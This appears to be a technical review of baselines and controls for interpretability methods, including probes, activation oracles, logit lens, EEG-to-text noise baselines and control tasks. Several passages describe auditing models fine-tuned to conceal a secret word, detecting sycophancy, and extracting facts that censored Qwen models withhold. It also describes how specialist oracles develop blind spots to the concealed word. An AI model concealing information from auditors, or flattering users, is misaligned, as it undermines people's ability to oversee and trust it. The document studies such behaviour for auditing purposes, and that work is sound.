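The frequencies should also come from data outside the test set, such as a training set. If 20 answers are equally likely and the test set has 100 examples, the most common answer will typically make up about 9% of the test set by chance. Someone who picked that answer after seeing the test labels would score about 9%, while someone who had to choose beforehand would average 5%.

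### More than one guess

A logit lens that counts as correct whenever the answer is among its top ten tokens has ten guesses. The fair comparison is a guesser with the same number. If the answers are sorted from commonest to rarest, the best score with *K* different guesses is

*G*ₖ = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ.

Suppose that, of 100 athletes, 60 play basketball, 20 football, 10 tennis, 5 golf and 5 hockey. Always guessing the most common sports scores 60% with one guess, 80% with two and 90% with three. With 20 equally common answers, ten guesses score 50%.

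Sampling one decoder repeatedly raises its score, though less efficiently than making distinct guesses, because samples can repeat an answer. A decoder that ignores the activation and guesses sports at random in proportion to their frequency is right 41.5% of the time with one try. With four independent tries, it is right at least once for about 76% of the athletes, while the best four fixed guesses would score 95%.

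Guesses are harder to count in a free-form description, which may mention several candidate answers. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used NLAs to look for secret words that fine-tuning had put into models. They sampled four descriptions of each vector and computed two hit rates: the share of all descriptions that contain the secret word, and the share of vectors for which at least one of the four descriptions contains it.

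Suppose that, under the any-of-four rule, "book" appeared in 40% of the cases where the secret was some other word, as it would if the four descriptions were independent and each mentioned it about 12% of the time. A hit for the model whose secret is "book" would then be weak evidence, while a hit for a word that almost never appears by accident would be strong evidence. The average over all the secret words can hide this, because a decoder that mentions "book" in every description and never names another candidate scores only 5% on 20 equally common words.

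Giving the decoder a list of candidates changes both its score and the score it would get by guessing. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on models that each concealed one of 20 words. Every oracle was more accurate when the researchers scored the 20 words directly instead of letting it write freely, and in the best case accuracy more than doubled. A random pick from the list is right 5% of the time. Since every oracle was right on at least 17% of samples, random guesses on the samples it got wrong would add only about four points, too few to double its accuracy. Torrielli and colleagues think that in free text, generic words such as "secret" take probability away from the right word.

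### Null inputs

Answer frequencies give the score of an ideal guesser. A null control measures how well a particular decoder guesses, and researchers can choose among several inputs for the control.

| Null input | What it leaves in place | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| No activation | The question and the decoder's own knowledge | The decoder may never have worked this way in training |
| A vector of zeros | The same, plus the step that inserts a vector | Zeros have no direction, which some decoders need |
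| Random noise of normal length | An input of the usual strength | Its direction is unlike that of any real activation |
| The average activation | Whatever the examples have in common | It may contain the commonest answer |
| A real activation from an unrelated prompt | An input of the kind the decoder normally gets | The decoder may follow its content |

Running a verbalizer with no activation measures the combined effect of the task prior, the wording of the question and the verbalizer's own knowledge. For an activation oracle, the researcher can do this by leaving the placeholders in the prompt and skipping the step that adds the activation. Removing the placeholders as well changes the prompt, so a difference in score could come from either the missing activation or the new prompt.

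Replacing the activation with zeros causes problems for some decoders. The oracle's formula, *h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖, divides the activation *v* by its own length, so a zero vector gives zero divided by zero. Some programs avoid the error by adding a tiny number to the denominator. The oracle then receives *h* unchanged, as it would with no activation. NLAs also rescale each activation to a fixed length, so they have the same problem. A linear probe does not, because with *h* = 0 it picks the answer with the largest constant *b*ₖ. If the researcher subtracted the average from every activation before training the probe, zero stands for the average activation.

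Random noise tests whether inserting any vector of the usual length is enough to produce the score. Zhang and Xin used random vectors for this purpose in the Pythia experiment. Torrielli and colleagues explain that an activation oracle receives only the vector's direction, so the length of the noise makes no difference there. But random noise points in directions unlike those of real activations. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with any given activation, whereas real activations from the same position in a prompt often point in broadly similar directions. Noise with the same average and the same correlations between dimensions as real activations is a more realistic substitute.

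The average activation keeps what the examples share, such as the topic and format of the prompt. If most of the athletes play basketball, the decoder may well answer "basketball" when given the average. Decoding the average is therefore a good way to find out how much the decoder can learn from the kind of text. Averaging cancels out much of each vector, so the result is shorter than a typical activation and needs rescaling unless the decoder does this itself.

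With the first, second and fourth inputs in the table, a decoder that always gets the same question and doesn't sample at random gives the same answer, *c*, for every example. Its null score is then *p*(*c*). With the five sports above, that could be 60% if the answer is "basketball", 5% if it is "golf" and zero if it is "archery". A low null score may mean only that the decoder's default answer is rare, so researchers should report the null score, the outputs and the best constant guess together.

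### Inputs that break the decoder

A null score can also be low because the input stopped the decoder from giving any answer. If a decoder scores 62% on real activations but produces gibberish on random noise, its null score is zero, and the activations seem to contribute 62 points. They add only two points over a constant guess, which scores 60%.

Verbalizers do break in this way. When the MATS researchers disrupted a target model so badly that it wrote only a long string of fours, their oracle returned empty responses to its activations. Activations from a working model can also produce empty responses. In Torrielli and colleagues' experiments, one oracle's output was empty 14% of the time.

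A simple check is to count the null outputs that answer the question, whether right or wrong. If the decoder names a sport for 98 of 100 athletes with real activations and for 10 with noise, most of the drop in accuracy may come from the decoder failing to give an answer. Scoring a fixed list of candidates prevents empty or irrelevant output, because the decoder always ranks something first. But the input is still unnatural, and the ranking may be meaningless.

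A more demanding solution is to train a second decoder on null inputs, in this case noise. This decoder won't fail merely because the test inputs differ from its training inputs, and it can learn the best way to guess. Its score shows how well the same training can do without any information from the activations. Testing the original decoder on noise instead measures how much that decoder relies on its input.

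### The noise baseline in brain decoding

Researchers who translate brain recordings into text ran both tests before anyone applied them to activation oracles. In experiments that convert electroencephalography (EEG) recordings to text, electrodes on the scalp record electrical activity while a person reads a sentence, and a model tries to produce that sentence from the recording. Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* that earlier studies had not compared their results with results from pure noise.

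Many of those studies had also used teacher forcing in their tests, giving the model the true previous tokens at each step instead of its own predictions. This is normal in training, but in a test it shows the model most of the sentence, and the true sentence isn't available in real use.

Jo and colleagues trained models on either EEG or random numbers, then tested each on both. The table shows their BLEU-1 scores for BART, a pretrained language model, on one combination of reading tasks. BLEU-1 is roughly the percentage of output words that also appear in the true sentence.

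| Training input | Test input | Without teacher forcing | With teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.69 | 39.31 |
| EEG | Noise | 13.87 | 39.34 |
| Noise | EEG | 14.05 | 39.67 |
| Noise | Noise | 14.22 | 39.69 |

The model trained on noise did slightly better than the one trained on EEG. Teacher forcing nearly tripled every score, including those of models that had never received a brain recording. Without it, the models used a stock opening. Given EEG from someone reading a lukewarm film review, BART produced a sentence about a man's election to the US House of Representatives in 1946. Given noise, it described a man's education at the University of Virginia.

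T5, one of the other two models, did a little better on EEG than on noise. After training on EEG, it scored 16.64 on EEG and 15.42 on noise, and the gap was similar for a second combination of tasks. But a T5 model that received only noise, in both training and testing, scored 15.54 and 16.26 on the two combinations, so the EEG input added about a point at most.

Later researchers took up the criticism. *Bridging Brain with Foundation Models through Self-Supervised Learning* (2025), a survey, calls for noise baselines, results with and without teacher forcing, and tests in which models trained on EEG are given noise instead. In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) repeated the noise comparison with eight models on ZuCo, the recordings Jo and colleagues had used, and found no statistically distinguishable difference between EEG and noise.

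Zhang and colleagues blamed the data as well as the models. One person's EEG changes from day to day, and ZuCo has no recordings of one person reading the same sentence in several sessions. So they recorded participants silently recalling the same sentences 4 or 16 times over several days. They also stopped scoring by word matching, which rewards generic text, and instead measured the correlation between a vector predicted from the EEG and a language model's vector for the true sentence. On the new data, the eight models scored between 9% and 17% with EEG and between 1% and 7% with noise.

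This looks like a real signal, but the noise figures are doubtful. For all eight models, the noise score reported for the new data matches the ZuCo score on the same measure to two decimal places. Separate tests on different sentences would almost never agree so exactly, so the noise scores may have come from ZuCo alone. The models may also have been trained on the test sentences, since the researchers split the data by session and participants repeated sentences across sessions. If so, the models could succeed by recognizing a familiar sentence, which still requires reading the EEG but is much easier than decoding a new one.

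### Default answers in activation oracles

Activation oracles have stock answers too, such as the "10" and "12" in the MATS researchers' number-prediction test. The target model was Qwen3-32B with its written reasoning switched off, and the researchers asked the oracle for each answer before the model had produced any of it. The same two numbers came up whether the oracle received activations from the whole prompt or from only the formatting tokens just before the reply. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* lists this as one of three tasks on which text inversion couldn't help and the oracles performed at or near chance.

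The repeated outputs show that the oracle's stated answers didn't depend on the problem, but not that the activations lacked the answer. The researchers mention that the correct number might have ranked just behind the default, but they did not test this. The target model also might not have computed the answer by its middle layer, where they collected the activations.

A null run can help to separate a default from a weak signal. For each candidate answer *y*, the researcher computes

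log *P*(*y* | activation, question) − log *P*(*y* | null input, question).

An oracle that favours "10" for every problem also favours it with the null input, so comparing the two largely cancels the preference. If the right number then tends to rank first, the activation was affecting the oracle's probabilities even though its written answer never changed. Chen and colleagues used the same idea to give each output word a relevancy score.

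A default answer can also hide a signal in yes-or-no questions. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen models often say "no" whatever the question. In one test, the original oracle had to say whether the target model was being sycophantic, or adjusting its answer to please the user. Its accuracy was 0.50, no better than a coin toss. They then compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" and calculated the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen sycophantic example gets a higher score for "yes" than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The oracle's AUC was 0.83, while guessing gives 0.5 however common each answer is.

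Bauer and colleagues conclude that the MATS researchers' near-chance result was largely an effect of this default. That may be right, but the MATS researchers also calculated an AUC, which was 0.60. With only 10 sycophantic examples and 10 ordinary ones, the standard error is about 0.13, so their result is compatible with both guessing and an AUC of 0.83.

Checking that repeated answers agree does not replace a null control. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a model's secret word ten times and kept only the cases where at least eight answers agreed. Accuracy was 46.6% without the filter and 94.3% on the 19.4% of cases that passed it. The filter clearly helps with this task, but the answers of an oracle that always outputs "10" would also pass. Running the filter on null inputs would show how many default answers pass it.

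The MATS researchers also ran oracles without activations on topics that the Chinese government censors. Qwen3 models contain information about these topics but often refuse to discuss them or give false answers. The oracles were meant to read the concealed facts from the activations. The three prompts were about the persecution of Falun Gong, the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the detention camps in Xinjiang.

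The oracle produced censored information, but on the Falun Gong and Tiananmen prompts it sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. An oracle for Qwen3 is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3, so its weights already contain the same facts. The researchers suspect that training it to answer all kinds of questions made it less likely to refuse. Three prompts are too few to establish how often activations reduce what the oracle reveals, but they do show that a correct fact in its answer need not have come from the target model's activations. The researchers recommend the no-activation test as a standard check.

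### Information behind a score at the floor

Activations from unrelated prompts avoid the problem of unnatural inputs, but they can still contain the information the decoder is looking for. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a game of hinting at a secret word without saying it, with each copy given one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). They asked oracles to name the word from activations recorded while the copies gave hints, and again while the copies handled off-topic requests such as multiplying 15 by 27. They treat the off-topic score as a floor, reasoning that an oracle that often named the word there would be guessing or making it up.

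An ordinary oracle, trained on the original Qwen3-8B, did have a low floor. Bersia and Gaintseva applied the logit lens to one of the oracle's late layers while it read activations from copies of Qwen3-8B that had learned to give helpful hints about a secret word. When the copies were hinting, the secret word's median rank was 3 or better for each of the five words tested. On off-topic prompts, the best median rank for any of the words was 1,411.

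Yet the off-topic activations still carried a trace of the secret. A linear probe identified which word a copy concealed, or that it was the original model, with at least 98% accuracy, against 16.7% by chance. The probe may have recognized the individual copies rather than the words, because activations from each copy appeared in both its training and test data. Fine-tuning changes weights that affect the activations on every prompt, so an oracle that named the word on an off-topic prompt might be reading it from the activations. Activations from the original model, given the same requests for hints, would make a cleaner floor because that model has no secret word.

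Bersia and Gaintseva's main finding is that oracles trained on the copies were worse at naming the secret word than the ordinary oracle, even though someone auditing a suspicious model might well train an oracle on that model's own activations to make it a specialist. For copies that had learned to give helpful hints and had no other fine-tuning data, the ordinary oracle named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a copy with the same secret.

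In the most extreme cases, where the copies' replies consisted of neutral phrases such as "I understand", the oracle trained on a moon copy gave "moon" a probability of about zero when it read that copy, and gave its top guess 85%. A probe applied to this oracle's own activations still correctly identified every time which of the five words the target model was concealing, though that probe, too, might have recognized the copies instead of the words.

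An intervention provides better evidence that the oracle had usable information. Bersia and Gaintseva removed the effects of the oracle's training from layers 18 to 23. On activations recorded during hints, the probability of the secret word rose to between 1.5 and 3 times its previous level for all five oracles. The input activations were unchanged, so the increase must have come from a change in how the oracle used them.

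They also tested a copy that concealed both "leaf" and "moon". The figures below are each word's average probability when the copy gave hints.

| Oracle | "leaf" | "moon" |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original model | 0.060 | 0.320 |
| Trained on a leaf copy | 0.011 | 0.239 |
| Trained on a moon copy | 0.069 | 0.143 |

Bersia and Gaintseva write that the moon oracle gives "moon" a lower probability than "leaf", but in their own figures "moon" has the higher probability. The ordinary oracle already favours "moon" by a wide margin, so it is the useful baseline. Relative to that baseline, the leaf oracle's probability for "leaf" fell by about four-fifths and the moon oracle's probability for "moon" fell by more than half, while the moon oracle's probability for "leaf" hardly changed. The blind spot therefore depends on which word was present during the oracle's training.

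The cause isn't known. One plausible explanation is that every activation in an oracle's training carried a trace of the same word, while the training questions were about other things, so the oracle learned to ignore the trace. An oracle's confidence isn't a reliable sign of this failure, because the affected oracles often put a high probability on a wrong word. An auditor who gets a floor-level score from one oracle can try another trained on a different model's activations. In these experiments, the ordinary oracle usually found the word the specialist missed.

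## Why do trained probes need controls of their own?

If the same athletes appear in the training and test sets, a probe can score well by memorizing which sport goes with which name, even if the target model doesn't represent sport. The shuffled-example and null controls don't detect this. Given another athlete's activation, the probe returns that athlete's sport, and given random noise, it has no name to match to a sport. Its score falls in both cases, just as it would if the model did represent sport.

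### Shuffled outputs and shuffled labels

Shuffling a finished probe's outputs can't show what the probe could have learned by itself, so researchers train another probe of the same design on the same activations, with labels unrelated to the property. If this control probe also scores well, the original score is weak evidence that the target model represents the property.

The usefulness of a shuffled-label control depends heavily on how researchers shuffle the labels. Suppose they randomly split the earlier set of 1,000 rows, ten paraphrases for each of 100 athletes, into 800 training rows and 200 test rows. If they then shuffle the training labels row by row, LeBron James's rows carry a mixture of sports, and the control probe learns nothing that helps on the test set. It therefore scores near chance, and would do so even if the original probe had relied entirely on names.

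The alternative is to draw one random sport for each athlete and use it for all ten of that athlete's rows, in both the training and test sets. If James is assigned "tennis", a probe can learn to predict "tennis" from his name and be right on the test rows too. A score near 100% on these random labels shows that the original probe could have relied on names. Keeping all of an athlete's rows on the same side of the split prevents this, so the score on random labels should drop to chance.

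Row-by-row shuffling is still useful for catching other faults. For example, if a researcher tests 60 layers and reports the best one, luck will make the reported score too high. Repeating the selection with shuffled labels shows roughly how much luck can add.

### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) builds a standard procedure on the idea of one random label per name. The target model was ELMo, an early language model with two recurrent layers. The main task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe gives each word one of 45 grammatical tags, such as singular noun or plural noun. The procedure has five steps.

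1. Train a probe on the real tags and measure its accuracy on sentences outside the training set.
2. Draw one random tag for every distinct word in the corpus, with each tag about as likely as it is in the real data.
3. Give every occurrence of a word its random tag, in training and test sentences alike, whatever the context. If "dog" draws "adverb", it is an adverb everywhere.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on the same activations, using the random tags.
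5. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the selectivity.

The random tags have no connection with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word an activation came from and memorizing that word's tag. It can only guess the tags of words that weren't in the training set. If a share *s* of the test words also appear in training, and guesses are correct with probability *g*, the probe's highest expected accuracy is *s* + (1 − *s*)*g*.

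Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with larger ones that had a hidden layer, an extra stage of computation between the activation and the answer. These are their results for ELMo's first layer, in percent.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
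| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so nearly all of the extra capacity helped only with memorizing. Cutting the layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real tags. The most popular way to restrain probes at the time was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training. It didn't make the larger probe more selective.

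High accuracy on the control task shows only that the probe could have relied heavily on word identity. A probe that can memorize words may still use grammatical information in the activation if that predicts the tags better. Selectivity therefore doesn't measure how much the probe relied on memorization. The linear probe's 71.2% on random tags doesn't mean that memorization accounts for 71 of its 97 points on the real ones.

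Selectivity also depends on how hard the control task is. Hewitt and Liang's other task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, as "dog" depends on "barked" in "the dog barked". For the control, they randomly assigned each distinct word to point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with a hidden layer got 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. This doesn't show that the activations hold no grammatical information. The control has only three rules, which are easy to learn, and this probe beat the simpler one by 3.3 points on the real task. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might prefer the larger probe here.

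They also used selectivity to reconsider a comparison of ELMo's layers. Earlier studies had found that probes tag words more accurately from the first layer than from the second. The table adds a baseline in which recurrent layers with random weights process ELMo's word embeddings, the vectors that represent each word without its context.

| Activations | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | Hidden layer: accuracy | Hidden layer: selectivity |
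|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent layers | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

With a linear probe, the first layer's accuracy is 0.6 points higher than the second's, but its selectivity is 5.4 points lower. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that knowing the word is often enough to predict its tag. If so, the first layer could score higher on accuracy without representing grammar any better.

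A linear probe is barely more accurate on the second layer than on the untrained baseline, and the larger probe is slightly less accurate, so accuracy alone gives little sign that training added anything there. Hewitt and Liang argue that because the probe can't exploit word identity as easily in the second layer, its accuracy must come from something that training produced. This is plausible but indirect, since selectivity measures how well a probe could have used word identity and doesn't show whether it did.

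### Can an activation hold more information than its text?

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) criticized both the design and the purpose of control tasks. Control tasks give each word a single tag, which removes the ambiguity that makes context necessary for tagging. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love music", but a control task allows it only one tag. A lookup table that returns a word's tag from training, or the most common tag if the word is new, can therefore solve the control task as well as any probe. Choosing probes for high selectivity also favors those that memorize badly. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalize memorization, which also plays a large part in how people learn words.

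The two papers also interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their larger probe often mistook singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plural ones. They suspected that the probe was combining separate cues for plurals and for names to make a distinction that ELMo might not represent. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe made fewer errors overall, so it was less likely to mislead anyone about what the activations contain.

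Their more general argument treats probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the amount that an activation reveals about a label:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*).

Here *T* is the tag and *R* is the activation. *H*(*T*) is the average uncertainty about the tag, in bits, before seeing the activation, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. Nobody can compute *H*(*T* | *R*) directly, but a probe's cross-entropy gives an upper limit on it. The cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability the probe assigns to the right tag. It equals *H*(*T* | *R*) plus a penalty for how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. The penalty is never negative, so subtracting the cross-entropy from *H*(*T*) gives a lower limit on the mutual information.

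Pimentel and colleagues estimated the uncertainty about a tag in English at 3.61 bits. Their best probe on the activations of BERT, another early language model, reduced this to 0.23 bits, so it recovered 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A better probe would bring that estimate closer to the true value, and weakening the probe to make it more selective would only make the estimate worse.

They then apply the data-processing inequality, a theorem which states that processing can't add information. If *S* is the sentence and *f* is any fixed computation, then

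*I*(*T*; *f*(*S*)) ≤ *I*(*T*; *S*).

BERT computes its activations from the sentence alone, so they can't contain more information about the tags than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce identical activations, the activations also contain no less, because the sentence could in principle be recovered from them. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that measuring how much information about syntax the activations contain, in this sense, is pointless because the answer is already known.

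The proof is sound, but it also applies to a network with random weights, as long as that network gives different sentences different activations. Mutual information therefore can't measure what training adds. It also doesn't measure how hard the information is to use. For example, the sentence "1,022,117 is the product of two primes" fully determines the primes, 1,009 and 1,013, but few readers could name them. If a small probe could read 1,009 from a model's activation without having memorized the answer, the model would have done some of the factoring.

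Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that a model may make information easier to extract. They urge researchers to define ease of extraction rigorously but don't attempt a definition themselves. Counting a probe's layers isn't enough, because a probe with a single hidden layer can approximate any function if the layer is large enough.

Their own results illustrate the need. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a vector that ignores context, on tagging in eleven languages. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about the tags as fastText's vectors. But even after training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best, they recovered less from BERT in six of the languages, though the difference in Telugu was negligible. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the tags remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. With limited training data, the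 probes couldn't extract all the information in BERT's activations.

Both sides accept that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve all of the input, as Hewitt and Liang had already written. They disagree mainly about the purpose of probing. A researcher who wants to estimate mutual information should use the best probe available and doesn't need control tasks. If the goal is instead to learn what a model has already computed, the researcher needs to limit the probe and should report its size and training data along with the score. A control task then shows how well such a probe could score by recognizing words, although selectivity does not itself measure how easily information can be extracted.

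The inequality limits what an activation can reveal only if the text alone determines the activation. This condition matters for other decoders because it fails when an experiment includes several fine-tuned copies of a model.

### Untrained networks

Running a probe on a network with random weights is a null control for the network's training. The network still turns text into activations but has learned nothing, so the probe's score shows how well a probe can do using only an arbitrary transformation of the input.

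*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) used both this baseline and control tasks, and the two led to opposite conclusions. The paper studied the smallest version of GPT-2 with three methods: a linear probe (logistic regression), a probe with a hidden layer, and its own method, which has no separate classifier. That method trains a set of vectors to place before the text, so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag. The table gives accuracy in percent on real tags and on a control task with one random tag per word.

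| Method | Trained GPT-2: real | Trained GPT-2: random | Untrained GPT-2: real | Untrained GPT-2: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Probe with hidden layer | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Most common tag | 12.58 | 6.58 | 12.58 | 6.58 |

On the trained network, prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.80 points, so it appears to learn the most by itself. On the untrained network, it does little better than always giving the most common tag, so it appears to learn the least. Li, Cotterell and Sachan attribute the contradiction to the assumption that accuracy on a control task can come only from the probe. The probe with a hidden layer got 69.58% of the random tags right on the trained network and 45.71% on the untrained one. Its design was the same for both, so the difference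 must come from the activations.

This makes sense, because a probe can memorize a word's random tag only if the activation identifies the word. Hewitt and Liang's earlier results went in the opposite direction. Their linear probe got 75.7% of the random tags right on the untrained recurrent layers, compared with 71.2% on ELMo's first layer (both calculated as accuracy minus selectivity). This may be because they randomized only the recurrent layers and kept ELMo's word embeddings, while Li, Cotterell and Sachan reset every parameter in GPT-2. A report of an untrained baseline should therefore specify which parameters were random.

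Prompting may score low on the untrained network because it works by steering GPT-2's own computation, and a random network may have no useful computation to steer, a possibility Li, Cotterell and Sachan raise. The low scores therefore don't prove that prompting learns little by itself. A null input that breaks a verbalizer creates the same problem. A separate probe doesn't depend on the network in this way, so the untrained baseline is a fairer test of probes than of prompting or verbalizers.

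The untrained-network baseline shows what the network's training contributes, which mutual information can't. In classifying names, such as labelling "Disney" as an organization, the probe with a hidden layer scored 88.43% on the trained network and 35.87% on the untrained one. Always giving the most common label scored 15.91%. The probe could therefore learn something about names from the untrained network's activations, but training the network made names far easier to classify.

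An untrained network differs from a trained one in almost every respect, so comparing them can't show which part of training made the difference. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) made a narrower comparison between two groups of small models that read sequences of two types of bracket. One group learned to predict the type of the innermost open bracket, and the other learned to predict how many brackets were open. Jiang then trained probes on both groups to read the type of the innermost open bracket.

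A probe could have used several shortcuts to predict the answer. At the positions Jiang tested, probes given only the current bracket or only the position scored about 50%, which is chance, but a probe given the number of each kind of bracket so far scored 75%. Jiang therefore built a test set in which sequences with different answers had identical counts and identical recent brackets. On this set, these baselines scored exactly 50%.

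On this test set, probes for bracket type on the third of a transformer's four layers scored 96.1% when the model had learned to predict the type and 54.3% when it had learned to predict the number of open brackets. The number has eleven possible values and the type only two, so Jiang also trained models on a two-valued version of the number. Probes on these models scored 56.0%, and a probe with a hidden layer did no better. All the models received the same kind of input, so the difference must come from what they had learned to predict. The near-chance scores also show that the probes couldn't compute the bracket type by themselves.

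### Position as a shortcut

When a model writes a long answer, a probe may succeed by recognizing how far into the answer an activation comes from. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had to deal with this problem in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. They copied the activation at each token of the reasoning into a separate run in which the same model had to answer at once. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't.

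They trained linear probes to predict this label for 25 tasks and two models, and tested each probe on questions it hadn't seen in training. The average AUC was 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B. But activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by estimating an activation's position and predicting the success rate at that position.

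Mehrafarin and Konstas tested this with two kinds of control probe. The origin control follows Hewitt and Liang but uses positions instead of words. For instance, every activation at position 40 gets the same random label, so a probe can predict the labels only by recognizing positions. The within-position control shuffles the real labels at position 40 among the questions. This preserves the true success rate at that position but removes the relationship between each activation and its label.

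| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels (AUC) | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control (AUC) | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control (AUC) | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity, origin | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity, within-position | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The origin control's scores are above the guessing level of 0.5, so probes can recognize positions to some extent. The within-position control addresses the original worry more directly. Knowing the success rate at each position raises the score only 0.03 to 0.05 above guessing, while the real probes score about 0.3 above it. Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 probes, though it was only 0.042 for Qwen on a task about judging causes.

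Neither control tests whether the probes recognize easy questions. If most activations recover the answer on some questions and few do on others, a probe could score well by detecting general signs of difficulty, even on questions it has never seen. Shuffling labels among questions destroys this pattern too, so the control probe can't use it. Shuffling labels within each question would preserve every question's success rate and show how much a probe can gain from difficulty alone.

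Jiang's bracket sequences needed a different kind of shuffle because the labels, which are the numbers of open brackets, always start low and change by one at each step. Jiang kept these patterns by giving each sequence the complete list of labels from another sequence. Probes trained on the real labels reached 100% accuracy, while the control probes averaged between 24.15% and 24.32% over ten such shuffles and three trained copies of each model. Guessing the most likely number at each position gives 24.23%, far above the 9% expected from picking one of eleven values at random.

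Jiang's shuffle control does not measure selectivity in Hewitt and Liang's sense, although Jiang presents it that way. Hewitt and Liang's random tags follow a rule that still holds on the test set, so a probe can get them right by memorizing words. After Jiang's shuffle, only position connects the labels with the test sequences, so even a probe that can memorize a great deal should do no better than the baseline. The result rules out position and label frequency as explanations. Jiang's comparison of models trained to predict different things is better evidence that the probes didn't solve the task themselves.

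### Deleting what a probe has found

After a probe succeeds, researchers often delete the direction it uses from the model's activations. For an activation *h* and a direction *ŵ* of length 1, the deletion gives *h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *ŵ*)*ŵ*. If the model then does worse at its task, they infer that it relied on the property the probe decodes, and if its performance doesn't change, they infer that it didn't.

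Jiang found that deleting what a probe reads usually fails to remove the property from the activations. In one model that tracked whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones, a probe had an accuracy of 0.987 before the deletion, and a new probe trained on the altered activations had 0.988. This can happen when an activation stores the same value twice, as (*y*, *y*). If the probe reads the first copy, deleting that copy leaves the second intact. The model may have been using either copy, so a drop in its performance, large or small, doesn't show whether it needed the value. Training a new probe after the deletion takes little compute and can show whether the property is still there.

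Jiang's remedy is to delete one direction after another, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe can find the property or a fixed limit is reached. Deleting many directions harms the model whatever they encode, so the result needs to be compared with deleting the same number of random directions. In a small transformer that counted open brackets, deleting 32 of the probes' directions from one layer removed 83% of the model's above-chance accuracy, compared with 4% for random directions. Deleting 100 of the layer's 128 directions removed 93%, compared with 59% for random directions. The smaller deletion is much better evidence that the model depends on the probes' directions, even though the larger one removed more accuracy.

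### Shuffled labels beside a text baseline

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, used both shuffled labels and a text-only baseline. They gave language models stories in which someone comes to harm and asked how much responsibility or blame each person deserved. They then trained probes on five models to read factors that affect such judgements, including whether the person acted intentionally and whether they had a duty to prevent the harm. Probes for intention and duty reached nearly 90% balanced accuracy in the larger models. This measure averages the accuracy on "yes" and "no" examples, so guessing gives 50%.

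Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 50% in all five models. For the text baseline, Yu and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on strings of three to five characters from each story, giving more weight to strings that are rare in other stories. The original probes beat this baseline at most layers in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Yu and colleagues don't claim the same for the two smallest models, so passing the shuffled-label control didn't guarantee that a probe would beat the text baseline.

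They also used the shuffled-label probes as a comparison when testing whether the factors influence a model's judgements. They pushed the model's activations along each probe's direction and checked whether its ratings of responsibility or blame moved as psychological theory predicts. A shuffled-label probe is a good comparison because its direction comes from the same procedure but without the real labels. When they did this about 60% of the way through the models, 33 of 50 combinations of model, factor and type of judgement passed their tests against this direction, a random direction and the unaltered model. The tests treat all questions as independent, although many share a story, so some of the passes may be weaker than they appear.

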